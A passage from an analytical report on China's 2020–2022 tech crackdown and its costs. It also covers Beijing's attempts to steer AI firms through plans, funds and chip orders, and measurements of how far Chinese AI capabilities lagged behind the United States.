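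These reasons explain why regulators wanted to act, but not why they acted when they did. JD.com's complaint was five years old, and the securities regulator had been rushing Ant's listing through because a famous company would help Shanghai's new technology exchange. Many commentators therefore saw a political motive, either a wish to bring rich founders under control or a struggle between elite factions. A Wall Street Journal report that Zhang cites linked the halt to an investigation of who stood to profit from the listing.

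Ma later gave up control of Ant. Zhang says the aim was a more transparent company that no single person could dominate. A central bank worried about another Anbang would have wanted that, but so would a leadership that wanted to humble a rich critic. Most plausibly, regulators had real, long-standing complaints, and a political offence gave them permission to act.

### What it cost

Estimates of the loss in market value range from about half a trillion dollars to more than two trillion, mainly because they cover different companies and dates. The figures in the table come from Zhang, Fortune (2022), The Citizen (2022) and Inquirer's *Beijing’s regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023).

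| Fall in market value | Companies counted | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than US$800 billion | Chinese technology firms | Five months from a February 2021 peak | Zhang |
| From over US$2 trillion to under US$1.5 trillion | Platform companies among China's 100 largest firms | 2020 to 2021 | Fortune |
| US$2.1 trillion | Members of Hong Kong's Hang Seng Tech Index | 13 months from a February 2021 peak | The Citizen |
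| US$1.1 trillion | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com | November 2020 to July 2023 | Inquirer |

The figures depend heavily on the starting date. Technology shares in Hong Kong reached their record in February 2021, three months after the authorities halted Ant's sale, so a fall measured from that peak partly reflects the end of a boom. None of the figures separates the crackdown from other causes. The Citizen also mentions the slowing economy and the threat that the United States would force Chinese companies off its exchanges.

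The best evidence on start-ups comes from a study that tried to control for such causes. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, summarises their research on 168 Chinese industries from 2020 to 2022. Large platforms such as Alibaba, Tencent and Didi had a significant presence in 41 of these industries and little in the other 127. The researchers compared how investment changed in the two groups after February 2021, when new antitrust guidelines for platforms took effect. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown, drops out of the comparison.

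Monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66 per cent relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37 per cent. Most of the drop in investments came from early-stage funding. Investors apparently became wary of markets where the government might intervene again, even though weaker platforms should in theory leave more room for newcomers.

The study probably reflects the effects of the whole campaign, not just the guidelines, because the period after February 2021 also includes the Didi case and the new data laws. The halting of Ant's share sale before then may have frightened investors early and made the later drop look smaller. The percentages also describe a gap between two groups of industries, so they don't show how much total investment fell. If an investor moves 10 million yuan from shopping apps to an unaffected industry, the gap widens by 20 million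 although total investment is unchanged. Rong and colleagues found no sign that investors were mainly sending the money abroad, but it could have moved within China.

A much more dramatic figure deserves less trust. Fortune (2024) repeated a Financial Times report that the number of companies founded in China fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The figures came from IT Juzi, a Chinese data firm. Yicai's *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* (2024) reports that the firm's founder disputed this use of them, saying the data do not cover all start-ups. The number of new companies in the data also peaked two years before the crackdown. Observers quoted in KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda* blame the decline in start-up investment mostly on the separation of the American and Chinese economies. Chinese funds used to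 raise dollars from American universities and pension funds and repay them by listing start-ups in New York, and both governments made that harder.

### AI and "hard" technology

No one appears to have measured how the crackdown affected AI research. The main companies continued that research. Alibaba, which paid the largest fine, was among the companies that built the most large language models in Ding and Xiao's count for those years. It might have built more, or better ones, without the fine and the fall in its share price.

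AI start-ups may have suffered more than the large firms, because Alibaba and Tencent had been among China's most important investors in young companies. According to Fortune, both cut back their expansion plans, and Tencent's chief executive said in August 2022 that the company had "actively exited noncore businesses". It is unknown how much of the lost investment would have gone to AI.

Some analysts believe that the campaign helped China by pushing money and talent out of shopping and games and into "hard" technology such as chips. A summary of Zhang's book by the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2024) says the changes "steered investors from consumer tech businesses toward hardcore technologies". The government clearly wanted this shift. In December 2020 the Party newspaper People's Daily criticised internet companies for fighting over online grocery sales and urged them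 to pursue technological innovation.

In her 2022 article, however, Zhang supports the claim mainly with companies' announcements, several of which predate the campaign. Her largest example of new spending after the campaign is Alibaba's pledge of US$28 billion for cloud computing, including chips and operating systems, but the news report she cites for it dates from April 2020, six months before Ma's speech. Tencent promised US$70 billion for digital infrastructure in May 2020, and Alibaba unveiled its first AI chip in 2019. Zhang acknowledges that the big companies had been moving in this direction "for a while".

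Two of her examples do date from after the campaign began. Alibaba pledged US$1 billion in June 2021 to support developers and start-ups, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, raised US$10 billion to develop delivery vehicles and robots. Companies under investigation had a strong incentive to announce plans the government would like, and the announcements don't show that the companies spent the money or that the technology worked.

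American sanctions are another likely cause of the shift. Zhang herself writes that restrictions on Huawei and ZTE prompted a wave of Chinese investment in basic science and technology. A company that could lose its supply of foreign chips had reason to invest in Chinese ones even if no regulator asked it to.

Rong and colleagues found that new firms in the exposed industries became less likely to copy the platforms' business models. This is better evidence that the campaign changed founders' choices, but it does not show that they went into chips or AI instead, and the study does not track engineers. The campaign may have contributed to the shift, but the evidence for a large effect is weak.

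The crackdown did little for competition, either. In July 2021, the competition authority let Tencent buy Sogou, China's second-largest search engine, without conditions. In Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*, Zhang concluded that the crackdown had produced few, if any, positive results and seemed to have strengthened the dominant companies.

### The retreat and the courtship

Yan (2025), in a review of *High Wire*, dates the end of the crackdown to the spring of 2022. By May, as the economy weakened, some officials were signalling a softer approach. According to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, the authorities later allowed Didi to expand again, while the state bought small stakes in other companies. In July 2023 the central bank announced that platform companies had corrected most of the problems in their financial businesses. A few days later,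 the state planning agency publicly praised Alibaba and Tencent for their contributions to innovation.

Investors remained nervous. When the gaming regulator published draft rules in December 2023, the market reacted far more violently than the regulator had expected. According to Zhang, the agency merely wanted an achievement to report before the end of the year. She told The Wire China that agencies now had to be "extremely cautious", and she expected them to do too little about AI. The final rules on generative AI were much weaker than the first draft and exempted systems that a company did not offer to the public. As of spring 2024, she said, regulators had not investigated any AI firm for data violations.

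In February 2025 Xi Jinping held a widely publicised meeting in Beijing with the heads of private companies. They included Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, and Jack Ma, whose speech a little over four years earlier had preceded the crackdown.

Beijing kept its powers when it changed its tone. Caixin Global's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) describes a new campaign against price wars between platforms, with a list of 49 prohibited practices that the authorities first tried out on hotels and restaurants. Chinese regulators also blocked Meta's US$2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, on export-control grounds, according to a news item published with Rong and colleagues' summary.

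### Two readings of the crackdown

Anyone who already believed that Beijing commanded its technology firms could take the crackdown as proof. Zhang notes that Western commentators saw it as the Party's attempt to increase its control over private companies. A New York Times headline in July 2021 described what China expected from businesses as "total surrender".

But the crackdown also suggested that winning a technology race might not be Beijing's first priority, since a government determined to lead the world in technology would presumably not frighten investors away from its most successful technology companies. Kania had warned in 2019 that tighter Party control might prove self-defeating, and The Diplomat (2024) later argued that the fall in venture capital threatened China's technological ambitions. On this view, Beijing had plenty of control but was willing to damage its own industry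 for political ends.

The first reading is right that the authorities could stop what companies were doing. They halted a US$35 billion share sale with two days' notice and turned an entire industry into non-profit bodies with one document. Milder methods worked less well. Didi ignored advice to wait. Ant was slow to follow the instructions it received in December 2020, so regulators summoned it again the following April and made stricter demands. The Cyberspace Administration accused Didi of "feigning compliance" with earlier orders. The Administration had an interest in making Didi look bad, but the accusation was also embarrassing for the regulator because it implied that a company had been fooling the authorities.

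The Didi case is also evidence that Beijing could take data from a technology firm. Investigators ordered Didi to hand over records and collected technical evidence themselves, and their findings are detailed enough to suggest that they saw much of its data. Didi had reportedly answered an earlier official request with paper printouts. The crackdown may therefore have made later requests harder to resist, including requests for AI models, although none of these cases involved one.

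The crackdown gives much less support to the idea that Beijing can direct its firms. Alibaba lowered merchants' costs when the authority wanted it to, but a company with enough money can do that without inventing anything, and merchants will notice if their costs don't fall. The announcements about chips and robots come closest to showing direction, but most of the spending they described either predated the campaign or had other plausible causes.

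The second reading also has a weakness, because it assumes the leaders knew how much damage the campaign would do. In Zhang's account, they had too little information, their agencies went further than necessary, and they retreated once the damage was clear. They may not have seen tutoring and online groceries as part of a technology race. Some of the targets also deserved regulation regardless of the race. The crackdown is good evidence that Beijing would accept heavy losses in the consumer internet business, but its gentler treatment of AI firms since then suggests it would be more careful with an industry it considers strategic.

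Rong and colleagues' results suggest a practical reason for that caution. Investors seem to put less money into the kinds of business where the state has just intervened, so using its power to stop firms can weaken its power to direct them. A government that wants private investors to fund years of uncertain AI research has to convince them that it will not intervene in AI the same way.

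## Could plans, money and "national team" status steer AI firms?

The 2017 AI plan set targets for the size of China's AI industry as well as its standing in the world. Ding cites an estimate that the "core" industry, which makes general-purpose AI technology, produced about 10 billion yuan of output in 2016. The State Council wanted more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about US$150 billion) by 2030. Related industries, such as smart cars and robots, had a 2030 target of 10 trillion yuan.

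An output target does not help a company work out what to invent. The boundary between "core" and "related" industries was also so vague that officials could largely decide for themselves whether they had met the target. To influence what companies built, Beijing needed something more specific, and over the next nine years it tried endorsements, investment funds and direct instructions.

### The national team

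In November 2017 the science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek as the first members of the AI national team. Meng and Dai's *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’* reported at the time that each would create an "open innovation platform" in one field. These platforms offer software, data and computing power that smaller companies can build on. The ministry added SenseTime in 2018 and had expanded the list to 15 platforms by August 2019, according to DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019). That paper also describes what the first five companies got in return.

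| Company | Field | What the authorities opened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Self-driving cars | Space to test vehicles |
| Alibaba | Smart cities | City infrastructure |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | Public medical data |
| iFlytek | Voice and language | The court system |
| SenseTime | Computer vision | Surveillance systems |

The ministry expected each company to do research, work with others in its industry, share data and open-source software, support small businesses, and report its progress every year. These duties were loose, and a company might well have released such software anyway to attract developers. Other companies could apply to join by proposing their own fields. The ministry's experts judged each applicant's technical ability and what its platform was likely to achieve.

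The ministry was mostly endorsing work already under way. New America noted that none of the first four projects was new, and that officials seemed "keen to take credit for them". By January 2018 Baidu had released the second version of its self-driving platform, Apollo, and had dozens of partners in the car industry. DigiChina thought the companies would probably have built their platforms without central planning, as leading AI firms did elsewhere. Many members competed in one another's fields, so the ministry evidently did not hold them to the division of labour it had announced.

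Ding nevertheless counted the scheme as picking winners, because the ministry's backing might help Baidu win over carmakers or get Tencent more hospital data than its rivals. Both descriptions fit, since the ministry chose companies that were already ahead and gave them access to things only the state controlled, which could help them stay ahead. Tencent's system screened hospital patients in Shenzhen for diabetic eye disease, and iFlytek worked with the Shanghai courts on software for handling cases. A company that wants to keep such a customer has reason to keep improving its medical scans or court software, so the scheme gave officials some influence over products.

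Government data was a smaller part of the reward than many foreigners assumed. Cheng and Lim examined the state as both a customer of and an investor in AI companies. They found that contracts and regulations tightly control what companies can do with government data, and that companies often rely on public, synthetic or in-house data instead.

The choice of fields was a bigger problem than the choice of companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese leaders in 2017 mainly thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, and did not yet see the potential of generative AI, which produces text and images. The first five platforms fit that view closely. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Chinese developers were behind, despite years of heavy investment. Chinese officials were not the only ones who failed to foresee this, but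 they could not order firms to build a product they had not thought of. Public support did reach language models through the state-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped build more of the early Chinese models than any company did.

### Ministries and provinces

Ding describes a struggle between ministries over who would run AI policy. A 2016 plan had given the job to four agencies: the planning agency, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. The 2017 plan put a new office under the science ministry and did not mention the other three. When the office opened four months later, it included some 15 agencies. The industry ministry published its own three-year AI plan the following month. The planning agency had also launched an alliance of more than 200 companies. New America said such alliances had a mixed record in China.

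A similar quarrel broke out in 2004, when prominent Chinese scientists attacked a draft of an earlier long-term science plan in the journal Nature. They thought the draft gave bureaucrats too much control over research.

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, went further than Ding and argued that the national plan was largely an upgrade of local ones. In 2015 and 2016, 14 provinces published 20 AI plans. All 14 published more after the State Council's announcement, and Zeng thought some were relabelling old plans to get money from Beijing. In Zeng's account, local officials and companies wanted growth and subsidies and gave little thought to competition with the United States. Zeng therefore concluded that foreign analysts who saw a coordinated national effort had "vastly" exaggerated Beijing's ability to organise one.

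Zeng's argument from timing is open to question. In 2015 Beijing had already published two broad industrial plans that covered automation or AI, Made in China 2025 in May and Internet Plus in July. Guangdong's plan of February 2016, one of Zeng's main examples, was for "intelligent manufacturing", so the province may well have been following Beijing's lead. But Zeng traces the first provincial plans to 2009, and those are harder to explain this way.

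The provinces' targets are better evidence of poor coordination. Eleven provinces set 2020 targets for their core AI industries that totalled 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target. Shanghai's and Sichuan's targets alone were enough to meet the national one. One widely cited estimate put the whole country's core industry at only 57 billion yuan in 2019. Nobody had divided the work among the provinces, and they were competing for the same engineers, investors and companies. In 2018 at least eight provinces and cities held AI conferences and tried to attract the same famous entrepreneurs. Beijing may have been content with this, since rivalry between provinces has helped China's economy grow for decades.

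Private companies had also started early. Triolo and Scott pointed out in *China's AI trajectory is set by entrepreneurs and international collaboration* (2019) that SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, three leading makers of facial-recognition systems, all existed by 2014. The 2017 plan therefore did not create them. Triolo and Scott also argued that companies led and the government followed, and that the best companies would have been world-class without official help. That last claim is hard to test, particularly for companies that sold cameras and software to the police.

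### What Beijing's signal moved

A government can change what people do without commanding them. Ding himself wrote that the many competing players were responding to "broad signals" from Beijing. Chinese start-ups received 11 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48 per cent in 2017, the year of the plan, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The jump overstates the plan's effect, because the State Council issued it more than halfway through the year and investors everywhere were excited about AI. But the plan did give managers of government venture funds a reason to look for AI companies, according to Carnegie. China already had a large system of these funds, many of them in inland regions that private investors avoided.

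Cheng and Lim found that local governments, which did most of the persuading, relied on subsidies, tax breaks and grants to bring AI companies into line with Beijing's aims, and made little use of orders or penalties. In their account, companies also helped shape the rules. A grant to open a laboratory in Chengdu lets the state influence where a company works and perhaps what it works on, but the company can turn it down.

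The plan also called for new AI degrees and for recruiting scientists from abroad. Existing national recruitment schemes had a mixed record. One brought in 1,510 scientists between 2009 and 2011, possibly the largest such influx in China's history. But several studies that Ding cites found that it had not attracted the best Chinese researchers overseas, who disliked the pressure to produce quick results in China's research culture and worried about their children's schooling. Meanwhile, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent opened laboratories in the United States to hire people who did not want to move.

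Some of the money went to companies that had little to do with AI. Zeng cites a Deloitte report claiming that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake and used the label to get subsidies. Nobody could have measured such a figure, and it is best read as a complaint. But officials who offer money for AI do have to judge whether a company really has it, which is the same problem that faced the official who wanted a better model from Lanting. Total financing for Chinese AI companies also fell, from 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019, although the plan had not changed.

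### How much did the government spend?

American officials sometimes assumed that Beijing was spending enormous sums. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* quotes a speaker at a US Air Force event who put the spending at US$12 billion and expected it to reach at least US$70 billion by 2020. Acharya and Arnold's CSET paper *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019) estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018.

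China publishes no such figure, so they estimated it. The finance ministry reported 64.9 billion yuan of spending on basic research and 371.8 billion on applied research and development. To find AI's share of basic research, they searched the grants of China's main science foundation for AI-related terms and checked the result against the foundation's own statistics. Both methods gave between 1 and 3 per cent. For applied work, they read the descriptions of 594 projects for which the government had invited proposals. Projects that clearly involved AI made up about 3 per cent of the funding, or a little over 10 per cent if robotics and "smart" infrastructure were included. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives civilian spending on AI of between US$1.7 billion and US$5.7 billion.

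The military estimate is much rougher. Acharya and Arnold assumed that science spending missing from the ministry's detailed accounts might be military, and that the army spent about the same share of its research money on AI as civilian agencies did. That gave at most another US$2.7 billion. They had only low to moderate confidence in their overall estimate and warned against quoting its components alone. But they were fairly sure that the total was not in the tens of billions, and it was probably comparable to what Washington planned to spend in 2020.

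Alibaba alone had promised US$15 billion for research, with AI as a priority, in October 2017. Companies often spread such promises over several years and do not always spend the full amount. Still, a government that supplies a small part of a company's research money cannot achieve much by threatening to withdraw it. Beijing may have gained more leverage since then. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, Recorded Future judged in early 2025 that the Chinese government probably spent more on AI than American federal and state governments did, while private investment was far larger in the United States. If so, Chinese companies depend more on public money than their American rivals do.

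### Guidance funds

The largest figures come from government guidance funds, and these are mostly fundraising targets. The funds mix public and private money, and in principle professional managers choose the companies. According to Ding, the funds set a combined target of 3.3 trillion yuan for 2016 alone. CSET counted 1,741 funds in early 2020, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan of a combined target of 11 trillion.

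*The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia 2023) reports that by the end of 2021 only 26 per cent of the funds had reached their target size, and only about a third had made any investments. The paper gives several reasons. Many regions had too few good start-ups or experienced investors. Local leaders changed jobs, and their successors had other priorities. It was also hard to tell whether a fund was doing well, because a promising company may lose money for years.

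Ding reported in 2018 that none of the 911 funds then in existence had achieved a successful "exit", meaning a profitable sale of its stake in a company. But more funds had started in 2016 than in any other year, and two years is very little time for a start-up to grow and list its shares. Later results were better. Wei and colleagues mention that three companies backed by one large fund, created in 2017, went public in 2020.

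Even a guidance fund with plenty of money has trouble steering companies. Under the rules, governments are supposed to leave investment decisions to the fund's managers, who know more about start-ups and want a profit. If officials comply, the money mostly goes where investors think it will earn a return. In practice officials often interfere, for instance by appointing a company owned by the local government to run the fund, which leaves people with less expertise choosing the technology. Little of the money reached AI firms anyway. Acharya and Arnold estimated that guidance funds were putting at most a few billion dollars a year into private AI activity.

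### The chip funds

Semiconductors received far more concentrated support. The national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, started in 2014 and raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, above its target of 120 billion, and another 204 billion in its second, according to Asia Financial. The fund backed China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, and the memory maker YMTC. Wei and colleagues consider it one of the most successful guidance funds and report a 125 per cent return on investment between 2014 and 2019.

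In the summer of 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency began investigating, within about a month, at least six people who held or had held senior posts at the chip industry's "Big Fund" or the company that managed it. They included the fund's president, Ding Wenwu, as Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China's Scandal-Struck Chip Industry 'Big Fund'* (2022) reports. The authorities also announced an investigation of the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, though BNN Bloomberg (2022) notes that they had not linked the cases. Tsinghua Unigroup, which Beijing had once promoted as a national champion in chips, had already collapsed under its debts. A Wuhan start-up that hoped to rival the world's best chipmakers also failed despite the city government's backing, according to Fortune (2024).

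These scandals suggest that Beijing had trouble supervising the people who spent its money. But the money may have achieved something, since SMIC and YMTC both survived and grew. The government also kept using the method, creating a third Big Fund in 2024.

A specific target can also become outdated. In October 2017 the science ministry invited work on an AI chip that would have 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of Nvidia's M40 by 2021. Officials could check whether a company had met this target, which made it a much better instruction than "lead the world". But Nvidia went on to release newer chips, so a Chinese company could have met the target and still been well behind.

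### Why trains were easier

High-speed rail is the usual example of Chinese state direction that worked. In the 2000s the railway ministry bought fast trains from foreign manufacturers on condition that they share technology with Chinese state-owned manufacturers, which later designed their own trains. The ministry was the only important customer, so foreign companies had to deal with it. The trains already ran in Japan and Europe, so Chinese engineers knew that the design worked. Anyone could check whether the copy reached 300 kilometres an hour.

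Telecoms had some of the same advantages. State-owned carriers such as China Mobile buy the equipment, and international standards specify what it must do. The Carnegie Endowment says that Huawei and ZTE's progress in 5G strengthened Chinese leaders' belief in industrial policy and influenced their approach to AI.

Biotechnology is a less encouraging comparison. Beijing began funding it in the 1980s and made it a national priority, with its own coordinating centre and dozens of key laboratories. Yet Ding reports that China discovered 2.5 per cent of the world's new drug molecules between 2007 and 2015, against 56.3 per cent for the United States. As with leading AI models, nobody can write down a new drug's design in advance, and most attempts fail.

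AI involves both kinds of task. Building data centres and supplying them with electricity is fairly similar to building railways. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* describes a plan called Eastern Data, Western Computing, under which several Chinese agencies coordinate the data centres and their power supply. Inventing a new training method is more like discovering a drug. Copying a rival's model falls in between, because the rival has already shown that the approach can work. State support should therefore be more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

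DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model put China at the frontier of AI in early 2025, was not on the national team, but it did have more general official help. Jamestown's analysts point to decades of support for Hangzhou's technology companies from city, district and provincial governments, and to a DeepSeek affiliate's national "high-tech enterprise" status. That is a reasonable case for public investment in a city's technology industry, but it does not mean that any official chose DeepSeek's research or expected its success.

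### Orders about chips

Since 2024 officials have given AI companies more specific instructions, and the best documented concern Nvidia. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told companies including Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with American export rules, so Beijing rather than Washington was blocking these sales. Early reports overstated the order's scope, and Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) corrected a sentence that said it covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips.

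Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and they did. According to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press report, the research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and predicted that in 2026 Nvidia's share would fall to 8 per cent while Huawei's rose to about 50. The report adds that by some measures Huawei's best chips roughly match Nvidia's H200. But much of the shift was due to American export controls, which blocked Nvidia's best products and gave Chinese companies a strong reason to find another supplier. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had about 95 per cent of the market before the controls.

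Training a leading model on Chinese chips was much harder than buying them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips after the success of R1. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them, but persistent technical problems, even with help from Huawei's engineers, drove it back to Nvidia for training. It kept Huawei's chips for running the finished model. The report relied on anonymous sources, but it fits what other developers said. A year later, many Chinese companies still used Nvidia for their most sophisticated models, according to *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), which summarises reporting by the South China Morning Post. They had built their tools and working methods around Nvidia's software, and one researcher estimated that switching to Huawei would add at least 50 per cent to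 a project's time and cost.

This is the closest thing to a straightforward test of Beijing's power to direct an AI company. DeepSeek appears to have cooperated, and so did Huawei, but the attempt failed because the hardware and software were not good enough.

Beijing then gave some ground. In July 2026 officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes the aim as to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", with self-sufficiency still the long-term goal. By August ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 chips each, according to Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026). Washington had reportedly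 licensed many more, up to 100,000 per company, though James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. In September the government signalled that it might also let companies buy another Nvidia chip, according to Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*.

The licences gave officials close control over imports, because a company had to explain each purchase. But officials were also responding to companies that could not get enough computing power. They had to choose between protecting Chinese chipmakers and helping Chinese AI developers, a choice that even a government with full control of both industries would face.

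Companies had meanwhile got around the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, mostly in South-East Asia. In November 2026 Washington restricted this too, and Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) quotes Tencent's president as saying that the new rule left everyone in China with less advanced computing power. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that within weeks Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, and that Alibaba and ByteDance were also revising their plans. These companies still had large Nvidia budgets more than a year after Beijing began telling them to cancel orders. The American rule seems to have changed their plans more than Beijing's preference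 for Chinese chips had.

Beijing's long campaign may still succeed. Chinese chipmakers will earn more from customers who have no alternative, and can use the money to improve their products. For now, though, the campaign is slowing work on AI. Z.AI, a start-up, had fallen behind schedule on its next main model, and its competitor Moonshot warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

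### Keeping people and companies in China

Officials have also tried to stop AI talent and technology from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the visitors would reveal confidential information. Chinese regulators later blocked Meta's purchase of Manus.

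Both measures use the state's power to stop things, and both are fairly easy to enforce. Border officers can check a passport, and a buyer as prominent as Meta cannot hide a US$2 billion acquisition. The measures may help China keep what its companies have already made, but their effect on future work is less certain, because researchers learn from colleagues abroad and investors want to know that they can sell a successful company. Triolo and Scott warned in 2019 that the best engineers would quickly notice if conditions got worse, and would resist working on anything the market did not want. Officials can keep such an engineer in Hangzhou, but a founder who saw the Manus sale collapse may start the next company abroad.

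## Were China's AI capabilities overstated?

Many people who thought Beijing commanded its AI firms also thought those firms were about to lead the world. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, called this the conventional wisdom. The article contrasted it with the opinion of Jeffrey Ding, who then led China research at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI and thought China's prowess was exaggerated.

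Between 2018 and 2023 Ding and several colleagues tried to measure how good Chinese AI was. This is a separate question from who controlled the firms, since a government can completely control a mediocre industry. But the measurements matter to anyone who feared that Beijing would mobilise the firms, because a mobilisation would have threatened the United States only if the firms could achieve a great deal.

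### An index of AI potential

In his March 2018 report, Ding built an "AI Potential Index", which estimated each country's share of the world's AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33. He divided AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he averaged one to three measures, each expressed as a share of the world total. The index is the unweighted average of the four driver scores.

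| Driver | Measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of the semiconductor market; funding for makers of FPGAs, a reprogrammable type of chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | Number of AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies; investment in them, 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
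| Index | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data. Qi Lu, Baidu's chief operating officer, thought that was enough, because he regarded data as the "primary means of production" in AI. By Ding's index, data would have to count about 5.25 times as much as each of the other three drivers for China to match the United States. If data has a weight of *w* and the other drivers each have a weight of 1, the weighted totals are 48.5 + 20*w* for China and 124.6 + 5.5*w* for the United States, which are equal when 14.5*w* = 76.1. Dividing each total by the sum of the weights, 3 + *w*, converts it back to Ding's scale.

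| Weight of data (each other driver = 1) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 17.7 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 20.9 |
| 5.25 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 8 | 19.0 | 15.3 |

Ding reported that data would have to matter "over four times" as much as each other driver, which is correct but understates his result. He multiplied the data score by one factor and divided the other scores by the same factor, which he found had to be 2.29. The relative importance of data is that factor squared, or about 5.25. Extra weight on data helps China mainly by lowering the American score. China's score hardly changes in the table, because its share of the world's phone users is not much higher than its average on the other drivers.

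The ranking also stays the same with a different estimate of investment. Ding used an estimate that Chinese AI companies received 6.6 per cent of the world's investment and American ones 43.4 per cent, but he mentioned another that put the shares at 33 and 51 per cent. With those figures, China's index rises to about 19 and America's stays at 33.

The index's measures are less precise than its arithmetic. A count of American phones leaves out the data that American companies collect from users abroad. Funding for FPGA makers is a poor guide to the supply of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. China was even weaker in GPUs. Four of the ten largest American chipmakers specialised in them, compared with none of the ten largest Chinese chipmakers. Ding called the index a first attempt and said the relative sizes mattered more than the exact numbers.

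The index also measured only one point in time, and China's position was changing. China's share of presentations at the AI conference rose from 12.1 per cent in 2010 to 20.5 per cent in 2015, while the American share fell from 55.2 to 48.4 per cent. "About half of America" was a fair description of what China had to work with in around 2016, but the trend mattered more than the level for predicting 2025. Ding suggested calculating the index for earlier years to find that trend.

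### Twenty-six models

By 2023 researchers could look at the models themselves. Ding and Xiao chose 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, aiming to include the most significant by parameter count and training compute. Some handled only text, while others also handled images or video. Ding and Xiao must have used other criteria besides size, since one of the 26 was trained in a few minutes on a single chip. They read the technical papers, followed Chinese discussions online and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories.

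They concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" Western ones. The more precise, often-quoted estimate of a lag of one and a half to two years comes from Ding's interview with Asterisk magazine that June, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. Ding said Chinese laboratories took that long after the release of GPT-3 to produce models that did as well on standard tests.

Counting parameters made the lag look shorter. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and within a year Huawei had a model with more parameters, PanGu-α. But Huawei's team stopped training early, after 796 petaFLOP/s-days, about a fifth of GPT-3's 3,650. (A petaFLOP/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion calculations a second.) Alibaba cut the training of its PLUG model from a planned 120 days to 35. The first Chinese models in the sample with roughly as much training as GPT-3 came from Inspur in October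 2021 and Baidu that December, 17 and 19 months after OpenAI's announcement, which fits Ding's estimate well.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence caused the most excitement abroad with WuDao 2.0. In the summer of 2021, the academy announced that the model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. One English-language headline called it "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China". Ding and Xiao found that WuDao 2.0 was a series of separate models, and that no paper clearly described one with 1.75 trillion parameters.

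Nearly all these developers depended on American technology. Seventeen of the 26 models used Nvidia chips, three used only Chinese-made ones, and the developers of the other six did not disclose enough to tell. Baidu's researchers advertised that one of their models had been trained on Huawei chips, though it had also used Nvidia's. The software was mostly American too. Ding cited a 2021 survey of computer vision researchers and students in which only about 3 per cent said they would use a Chinese programming framework such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle. The dependence on chips gave Washington much more leverage than the dependence on software, because anyone can download the main American frameworks for free.

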